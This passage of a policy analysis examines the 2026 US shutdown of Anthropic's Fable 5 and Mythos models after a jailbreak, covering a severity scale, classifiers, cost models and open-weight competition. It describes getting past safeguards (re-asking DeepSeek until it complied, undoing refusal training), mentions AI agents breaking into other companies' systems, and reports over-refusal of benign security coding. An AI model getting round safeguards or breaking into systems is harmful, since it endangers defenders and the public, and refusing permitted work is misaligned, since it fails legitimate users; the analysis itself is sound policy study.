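| Breadth | Not scored | High, because the bypass opens the full range of hacking tasks |
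| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Uncertain, because the request was simple but the researchers did some steps by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low while Amazon kept the technique private, high after Moussouris described it |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The weaker claim, that Amazon reached "portions" of Mythos, could lead to almost any level. If those portions gave attackers even a small advantage, the capability gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count. Those scores could be high for a simple, public technique that works on many kinds of code. A slight disagreement about uplift could therefore determine whether a jailbreak needs an urgent response or none at all.

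Moussouris's argument against the controls could also be used to support a higher score. She said the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and the lack of a quick fix is one of the reasons for raising a level. Anthropic has not made clear whether evaluators could use that reason when the capability gain is zero.

The scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have identified the most important fact. Officials would have needed to show that the technique could get something from Fable 5 that an attacker could not get from a weaker model.

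### Criticism of the scale

Anthropic published the draft just after a dispute in which it had argued that its own model's jailbreak was minor, mainly because other models could do the same. Under the draft, that argument alone is enough to end the scoring. This does not make the rule wrong, since uplift is a sensible measure of danger, but it does make it important who measures the capability gain.

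Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so they have a reason to give low grades. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and reports that those developers dispute how severe its findings are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, but they want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

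They also describe an improvement after the June order, when Anthropic opened a channel for anyone to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons is much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, which counts in the government's favour even if the government was wrong about the bypass.

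Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale for rating software flaws that Anthropic modeled it on. A CVSS base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected computer is. US agencies still relied on these scores for years to decide which flaws to fix first, until the cybersecurity agency CISA replaced that approach with one that gives more weight to circumstances.

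The CJS scale has a similar gap, since none of its four axes covers what the model can reach. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. This matters less for the June dispute, which was about what Fable 5 would tell any user who asked, than it would for a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents could act on other computers themselves.

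Resilient Cyber also argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the National Security Agency, so it would not be fully independent of the parties to the June dispute either. Anthropic calls its scale an early draft and does not appear to have published a revision.

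### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic maintained that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, but it still trained the new classifier, which it says stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. According to the company, the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware notes that Fable 5 can still identify the flaws in Amazon's report, because the classifier filters requests and doesn't change the model's abilities.

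The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic did not give a figure for reworded versions of it. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. That same month, Apostol Vassilev published a proof that such guardrails are impossible. He is a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, the department that had issued the order. According to Resilient Cyber's summary of the proof, no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt, since people can phrase a request in endless ways.

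The proof shows that some way past the guardrails always exists, but not that an attacker could find it easily or that it would lead to anything dangerous. Anthropic could therefore make a useful repair, which it did in less than three weeks, but it could not have met the demand officials reportedly started with.

Most of what is public about the government's view of the repair comes from Anthropic. The company wrote that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement covers the old safeguards too, the department's testers rated them more highly than the order implied. But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but had a gap that still worried the testers.

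Some later reports changed what Anthropic had written. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applied the praise only to the new safeguards. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, a claim Anthropic had not made.

The repair led to more refusals for defenders during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's own list treats as benign. The Resilient Cyber article recounts first-hand how a search for recent research on jailbreaks triggered the safeguards, and Fable 5 handed the question to Opus 4.8. That refusal may have been due to the wide safety margin that Fable 5 had from the start, so it can't show how much the new classifier increased refusals.

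The safeguards were still hindering defenders in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that those on its generally available models, which by then included Fable 5.1, "block most cyber work", and that the company was still trying to reduce mistaken refusals for secure coding. Security professionals who applied and qualified could get one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, all of which included Mythos 5.1. This lets Anthropic consider who is asking, which a classifier cannot easily do from the request alone. It helps ordinary programmers less, since they also need to find and fix flaws in their own code but may not qualify as security professionals.

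## Whether attackers or defenders lose more from a shutdown

Even when a bypass gives attackers something new, shutting the model down can do more harm than good, because defenders lose it too. Which side loses more depends on what each does with a Mythos-class model and how much of that it could do with another model. Researchers know more about the defensive uses, because defenders publish their fixes while attackers hide their methods.

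### What defenders have found and fixed

Anthropic uses Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard, which on November 2 stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
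| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

More than 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review, so some are probably false alarms. The 6,009 confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers do not plan to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a flaw counts as patched if a patch arrives after the report, whether or not the report led to it.

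VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, interprets the same records much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the dashboard's detailed ledger, just 15 more than in early September. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while VulnCheck relied on the ledger's status labels. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

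VulnCheck has criticised Glasswing, but its chief executive, Anthony Bettini, signed the June open letter against the shutdown order, according to SC Media.

The ledger also leaves out most of the work by Anthropic's partners, because companies such as Microsoft fix flaws in their own products without listing them there. Anthropic wrote in an early update on the project that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to identify 271 flaws that it fixed in one version of its Firefox browser. Two Firefox versions earlier, the weaker Opus 4.6 had helped it find 22. The difference is striking, but Mozilla was not running an experiment and may have searched harder the second time.

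Counts of flaws can also exaggerate the benefit. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a VulnCheck researcher, examines flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

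On October 13, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, more than it patched in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that the company credits large language models for the volume. Before June, Microsoft had averaged about 100 fixes a month, according to figures from Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, cited by Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. This is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but Microsoft uses more than one model, and the totals do not show how many flaws it would have missed without a Mythos-class model.

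### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch only protects organisations that have installed it. The credit rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for other flaws. The data, reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026), come from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they predate Mythos and the delays may have changed since.

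Attackers are usually quicker than defenders. The security company CrowdSec collects attack reports from about 500,000 servers that run its software. Its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers began exploiting 36% of them within a day of the flaw's publication, and 85% within 30 days. The sample contains only exploited flaws, so these figures do not show that attackers reach a typical flaw that fast.

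Publishing a patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals where the flaw was. Google's threat analysts think attackers may now find it easier to have AI do this comparison than to look for unknown flaws, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. An organisation that takes three months to install updates could therefore become temporarily less safe when researchers find and fix more flaws.

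The backlog also reduces what defenders lose in a short shutdown. Weeks before the order, Anthropic had listed 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 that it rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones. With so much work waiting, an 18-day break in the search for new flaws would hardly have slowed the repairs. In October the company still described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

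Defenders would lose more if they were using the model to clear the backlog by confirming and patching flaws, or to check new code before releasing it. How much more depends on how well other models do these jobs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, two of the models that defenders could have switched to in June. They asked the models to patch six serious and complicated flaws, varying the instructions and sometimes letting a model check its work and try again. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

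Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers tested only six hard cases, which can't show how the models do on routine repairs, and they did not test a Mythos-class model. If Fable 5 would have failed just as often, defenders lost little by switching. But if it writes much better patches, the replacements were weakest at patching, the work defenders most needed to speed up.

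### What attackers have done with AI

By November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published vulnerabilities for 2026, about twice the total for all of 2025. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

Because the total doubled, a steady share means that attackers exploited roughly twice as many flaws. Other counts show smaller increases in exploited flaws. Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total.

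The website Zero Day Clock, which tracks exploitation, deliberately does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited. More organisations can now assign official identifiers to flaws, so the number of published flaws would have grown even if nothing else had changed. The share is also a poor measure of what attackers gain from AI, since it doesn't show whether they used a model, or which one.

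Most published flaws matter little to attackers. Microsoft researchers found that attacks concentrate on a small set of high-impact flaws (Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*). By mid-October, only 26 Microsoft flaws had joined the US government's list of exploited flaws that year, out of more than 4,000 Microsoft had patched. Defenders do more good by fixing one of those 26 than by fixing hundreds of obscure bugs.

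Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that AI finds for defenders. VulnCheck reported in July that attackers had exploited 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November it had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because researchers report flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them first.

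There is less direct evidence of AI-assisted attacks. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes state-backed groups using AI for partly autonomous attacks, while the previous edition dealt mostly with hypothetical ones. The best-documented autonomous attacks of 2026, including the one on Hugging Face, came from AI developers' own tests. Moody's noted that nobody had publicly documented a comparable campaign by real attackers.

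Moody's analysts think high computing costs and restricted access to frontier models are holding such campaigns back, though probably only temporarily. If they are right, restrictions on access protect people for a time. But spies and criminals seldom reveal their tools, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence that they are not already using frontier models.

### Tests of Mythos and its substitutes

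Laboratory tests can show what a model makes possible before anyone uses it in an attack. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in two ways. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. In a "cyber range", it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network of several computers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step attacks.

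One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Every earlier model had failed all ten attempts at the other range, Cooling Tower, but Mythos Preview completed it in three out of ten.

Neither range had people defending it. Security software recorded the attacks but did not block them, and a model lost no points for setting off alarms, according to the institute's paper on the ranges. As Quinn reported, AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. The results are more worrying for organisations that take months to install patches and have nobody watching their alarms.

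The research group Epoch AI published a broader comparison of Mythos and its competitors on June 11, the day before the order. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some experts thought the two were equal.

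Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, often for a flaw that the testers have already described to it. Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark for discovering flaws, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations published. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may be because Mythos is better at finding flaws, but Anthropic had also given its partners usage credits, so they may have searched more. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which other AI tools had already checked, it found one real vulnerability, of low severity.

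Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, and less certainly better at finding flaws. Its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. In VulnCheck's figures, Claude's severity ratings still differ widely from those of maintainers, but the figures don't compare Mythos with earlier models.

Attackers need exploits, and Mythos was furthest ahead of the alternatives at producing them, while defenders spend much of their effort finding flaws, which older models already did well. If a hostile group had Mythos, it could lose more from a shutdown than most defenders would lose by switching to Opus 4.8, which is a problem for critics of the shutdown.

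The argument is weaker for Fable 5 because less capable models could reproduce everything Amazon is publicly known to have got from it. Exploits are also useful to defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and so saves time in human review, the step that is holding up repairs.

### The 18 days offline

Anthropic, Microsoft, VulnCheck and Google have all published figures on flaws or attacks in 2026, but none of these figures measures the effect of the suspension. Anthropic did not update its ledger between May 22 and late August, so the ledger cannot show that effect.

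Microsoft's monthly releases show no obvious interruption. Microsoft fixed nearly 200 flaws in June, according to a Krebs article that Fullerton College reposted. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 570 for July and 400 for August. The June release came out three days before the order, and the July release came out two weeks after the controls ended. But Microsoft probably began many of the July fixes before the suspension, and it could use other models throughout. The total also nearly tripled from June to July, so an 18-day setback for some of the people involved would not be visible in these figures.

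We know even less about how the suspension affected attackers. Nobody has published evidence that attacks fell during it, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days beforehand, too short a time to establish a normal rate of attacks.

Commerce let US institutions return to Mythos 5 before Glasswing partners abroad could. Anthropic may be able to use its own data to compare how many flaws each group confirmed and fixed before, during and after the gap. The groups differ in other ways, but this comparison would be more informative than national totals.

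### A simple cost model

Without measured effects, officials have to estimate. A simple model at least shows which estimates matter. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the jailbreak is serious.
- *H* is the harm that attackers would do with a serious jailbreak, over the period in question, if they had no other model to use.
- *a* is the share of that help that attackers can get from other models.
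- *T* is the length of the suspension in days.
- *D* is the value of the model to defenders per day.
- *d* is the share of that value that defenders can get from other models.

Suspending the model prevents only the harm that attackers could not do with something else, and costs only the defence that other models cannot supply. A suspension therefore pays only if

*pH*(1 − *a*) > *TD*(1 − *d*).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the jailbreak is serious and would cause $5 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. The model is worth $3 million a day to defenders, who can replace 70% of that, so each day offline costs them $0.9 million, or $16.2 million over 18 days. If attackers can get a share *a* of the same help elsewhere, the suspension prevents $100 million × (1 − *a*) of harm. That exceeds the defenders' loss only if *a* is below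 about 0.84.

The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Defenders' loss | When the suspension pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.2 million | *a* below about 0.84 |
| Defenders can replace only 30% | $37.8 million | *a* below about 0.62 |
| Harm is $1 billion instead of $5 billion | $16.2 million | *a* below about 0.19 |
| Chance of a serious jailbreak is 0.2% | $16.2 million | Never |

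The open letter argued that other models could do what Fable 5 did. If so, *a* and *d* are both high, which doesn't by itself show whether the suspension is worth its cost. Suppose attackers and defenders can each replace 70% of what they lose. The suspension then prevents $30 million of harm and costs $16.2 million, so it is worthwhile. The critics' argument requires attackers to be better than defenders at switching models. Stamos's point that companies seldom have a tested backup model would support this, but nobody has measured the difference.

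### A two-day pause

Officials have options between an 18-day shutdown and no shutdown. They could pause the model for two days, compare it with other models, and keep it offline only if the jailbreak proves serious.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that two days are enough to find out for certain whether the jailbreak is serious. The two-day pause costs defenders $1.8 million. In the 2% of cases where the jailbreak is serious, the model stays off for another 16 days, costing them a further $14.4 million. That adds about $0.3 million on average, bringing defenders' expected loss to about $2.1 million. The policy prevents as much harm as a full suspension, and that harm exceeds defenders' losses as long as *a* is below about 0.98.

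Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one were wrong 10% of the time in either direction, defenders' expected loss would rise to about $3.5 million, and officials would let some serious jailbreaks through after two days. If attackers spread the harm evenly over the 18 days, these errors would allow up to $8.9 million more expected harm than a full suspension. The pause would still be the better choice, because it would save defenders $12.7 million relative to a full suspension.

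The advantage comes from what officials learn from the test, and they could leave the model on during the test if they would run it anyway. If the harm is spread evenly over time, pausing the model during the test is worthwhile only if *a* is below 0.84, the same threshold as before, because a two-day pause prevents a ninth of the harm and causes a ninth of the losses. A pause makes more sense if most of the harm would come early, as it might if a foreign laboratory were copying the model.

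Two days was not absurdly short in June, since Anthropic got a rough estimate of *a* on the first night from a comparison with other public models. A test on harder flaws might have taken longer.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the loss to people who use the model for something other than security. Suppose that 100 million users of Fable 5 each lost 10 cents' worth of use a day after switching to whatever else was available. That would add $10 million a day to the cost, or $180 million over 18 days. In the invented example, the suspension would then cost more than the damage it could prevent, even if attackers had no substitute. A two-day pause would still be worthwhile if *a* were below about 0.75.

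The model also doesn't account for repairs made during a shutdown. If Anthropic had switched Fable 5 back on unchanged, attackers could have resumed their work, and the suspension would only have delayed some of the harm. Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, so the suspension may have had benefits after it ended. But the company might have been able to train the classifier with Fable 5 still running.

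The losses from a shutdown vary from day to day. Defenders with a backlog of flaws to fix can stay busy for the first few days, then lose more as they run out of work they can do without the model. A company that has built the model into its systems may instead face the worst disruption in the first hours. *D* also rises as more companies come to rely on a model, while *a* rises as attackers get better alternatives.

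Some of the defensive loss from a shutdown falls on defenders outside the United States, and this weakens US security too. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that US security depends on the defences of foreign banks and other partners, because attackers can enter American systems through them. An official who counted only the losses to American defenders would therefore set *D* too low.

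The formula also uses average harm, but officials may reasonably care more about a small chance of a catastrophe than about a certain loss equal to the same average harm. They would then accept a suspension that fails the test. But they would need some evidence for the catastrophe, since a large enough *H* can justify suspending anything.

Whether attackers or defenders lose more has to be judged separately for each of the two models that went offline in June. Fable 5 had an enormous number of ordinary users, and the known bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Mythos 5 had few users and was unusually good at writing exploits, so the case for switching it off would have been much stronger if officials had solid evidence that a hostile group was using it. Even then, cutting off only the suspected group would have harmed defenders far less than shutting down the model.

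## What a shutdown cannot reach and whom else it affects

The June order worked because Anthropic is an American company and runs its models on computers it controls. But attackers can also get models from suppliers that American orders don't apply to. Many of the people who lost access to Fable 5 lived in countries that had no say in the decision.

### Which models an order can reach

A government can switch a model off only if a provider is able to cut off access and must obey the government's orders. Maldonado points out that a shutdown power therefore applies fully only to hosted models in the government's own jurisdiction. If a Chinese company hosts a model in China, the US government can impose sanctions on the company, but only the Chinese government can order it to shut the model down.

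Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. US officials could order American cloud companies to stop hosting one. This would inconvenience customers who don't have the expensive servers that large models need, but they could rent servers in another country.

Publishing the weights also removes most other safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can no longer monitor users, ban them or add classifiers, and that users can often undo refusal training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

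Maldonado concludes that governments should evaluate open-weight models before publication. For most of the leading models, that would be up to China. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought in July that Beijing might soon tighten its rules. New rules could hold back future models but not those already published.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

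Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and checking how long ago a closed model first reached it. AISI compared hacking abilities in July and published a new comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in December. Lee and Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026).

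Others measured general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated an average for the year so far. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at the leading models on December 3. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
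|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | Several | 8–10 months |

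The Chinese company Z.ai makes the GLM models, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure.

The same benchmark study put the lag at only four to six months on public benchmarks. Developers can train a model on questions they have seen, so public scores may overstate its ability. In August, for example, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a public test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet Lee and Barry found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind across many tests. Fable 5's classifiers may also have lowered its score on the public test.

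AISI's December result matters most here because it compares an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Mythos 5 itself. The two performed about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. AISI had strengthened the networks' defences since the tests of Mythos Preview. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one network now had antivirus software on every machine. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards for the tests but ran Kimi as released, and Kimi refused nothing. A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

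Moonshot was catching up quickly. In July, its earlier model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5, according to NIST. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. K3.1 Pro still reached at least the level of Mythos 5.

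Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days later, on November 4. Even if Commerce had never lifted its controls, they could have kept this level of hacking ability from attackers for at most about that long.

In a June article for Luta Security, Katie Moussouris predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. At least one did match Mythos 5 on these tests, but in June attackers had no open-weight equivalent. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out that month, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

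### What a few months are worth

A lead of five months is useful if defenders use it to fix software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after gaining access to Mythos Preview. That was about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Organisations take a median of 107 days to install an ordinary patch, according to Moody's. If developers found and fixed a flaw within the first 41 days, about half of organisations would have installed the patch by day 148.

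Defenders can use the lead only while they have the model. A complete shutdown cuts off their access while foreign developers keep working, so part of the lead passes with little benefit to defenders. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the most capable closed models to prepare. By that reasoning, Commerce made better use of the period after June 26, when it let vetted institutions use Mythos 5 again, than of the two weeks before.

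Open-weight models already make slow patching more dangerous. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examined fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Supporters of a shutdown can also reply that many attackers use whatever is easiest to reach. Someone who would misuse a Fable 5 account may not bother to set up an open-weight model. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, agrees that criminals avoid extra work, but he notes that they still make money from flaws that are years old, and he has seen little evidence that they commonly use AI to create exploits for unknown ones. Shutting down Mythos would therefore hardly affect such criminals.

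Sanabria expects attackers to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack. AI is closer to doing that now than it was in June. Attackers also do not need their own servers, because Moonshot offers Kimi as a hosted service. Some already use open tools. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The argument from convenience is therefore weaker now than it was in June.

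### Users and governments abroad

The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). In that report, Carns did not say how many hospitals used it or what for. After only three days, few can have depended on it for patient care.

French politicians treated the order as a threat to France's independence. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Hart (2026) reports in *Trump’s Anthropic shutdown just made the case for non-American AI* that Gabriel Attal, another former prime minister, called the shutdown the start of "the AI war" and compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Attal and Bruno Retailleau, who called the order a "wake-up call", are both running for president,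 so they had a reason to put it dramatically. But the government's French AI and Digital Council also saw the order as a significant step towards normalizing such cut-offs.

British ministers were more careful. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued that Britain needed its own AI capacity for national security but did not mention the United States. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain's regulators for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. In Canada, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify.

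Many of these politicians want "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under their own country's control. Building this would be slow and expensive. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The European Commission's plan, published nine days before the order, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission had not decided how to finance the plan, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

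In Britain, 20 MPs backed an amendment that would require the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy within a year, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match the American models. She told Nolan that smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries would make more sense. A country that only wants protection against being cut off can get it sooner by running an open-weight model on its own servers. AISI lists this dependability among the benefits of open weights. But the best such models are Chinese, which is why Maldonado calls the order "a gift to Chinese open-weight developers".

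The next order could be worse for foreigners. During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If the company could tell Americans from foreign nationals, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. That would reduce the total harm, but it would also remove the pressure that American customers' complaints put on officials to lift the controls.

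### Whether customers changed suppliers

Chinese models were gaining American customers in late June. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had become one of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which offers more than 400, and that Microsoft was considering Chinese models for its platforms. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the previous two months a "breakout period" for open-source AI.

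The growth has simpler explanations than the shutdown driving customers away, although the timing fits that theory. The Chinese models were cheap, and Cloutier and colleagues stress that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the coding work customers had been paying Anthropic for. Neither report connects the growth to the order.

Nobody appears to have published figures on customers who left Anthropic because of the shutdown. Even those figures would miss part of the effect, because Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers rather than leave. Anthropic's sales by country before and after June would be better evidence, particularly if foreign sales grew more slowly than American ones. The company may have to publish some of these figures if it lists its shares.

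### Whether companies now tell governments less

Maldonado shares Ben Murphy's worry that the order will make companies less open with the government, but gives no example of a company that has become less open. Developers' public conduct since June mostly suggests the opposite. According to press reports that HSF Kramer cites, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, and OpenAI was expected to comply. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

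These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part in it secret for long. Fear may also explain some of the cooperation. HSF Kramer notes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the government's "voluntary" review. That threat can get officials access to a model, but it gives the company no reason to disclose a weakness that officials have not asked about.

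Companies may also have become less willing to report flaws in one another's models, as Amazon had done, but the public would not know. CAISI could publish the number of outside warnings it received before and after June without naming the companies or describing the flaws. Until someone publishes such figures, the claim that the order discouraged disclosure is plausible but untested.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

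Critics of the order often compare it to the US controls on encryption. Moussouris joked about bringing back the T-shirts that protesters in the 1990s printed with encryption code to mock the law that classed it as a munition.

Until 1996 the US government regulated most strong encryption under the same rules as weapons, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. The 128-bit keys that Netscape used in the American version of its web browser have 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

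Foreign users therefore had weaker protection, and American companies had to maintain two versions of their products or sell the weak one to everybody. In 2015, long after the rules ended, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which programmers had never removed.

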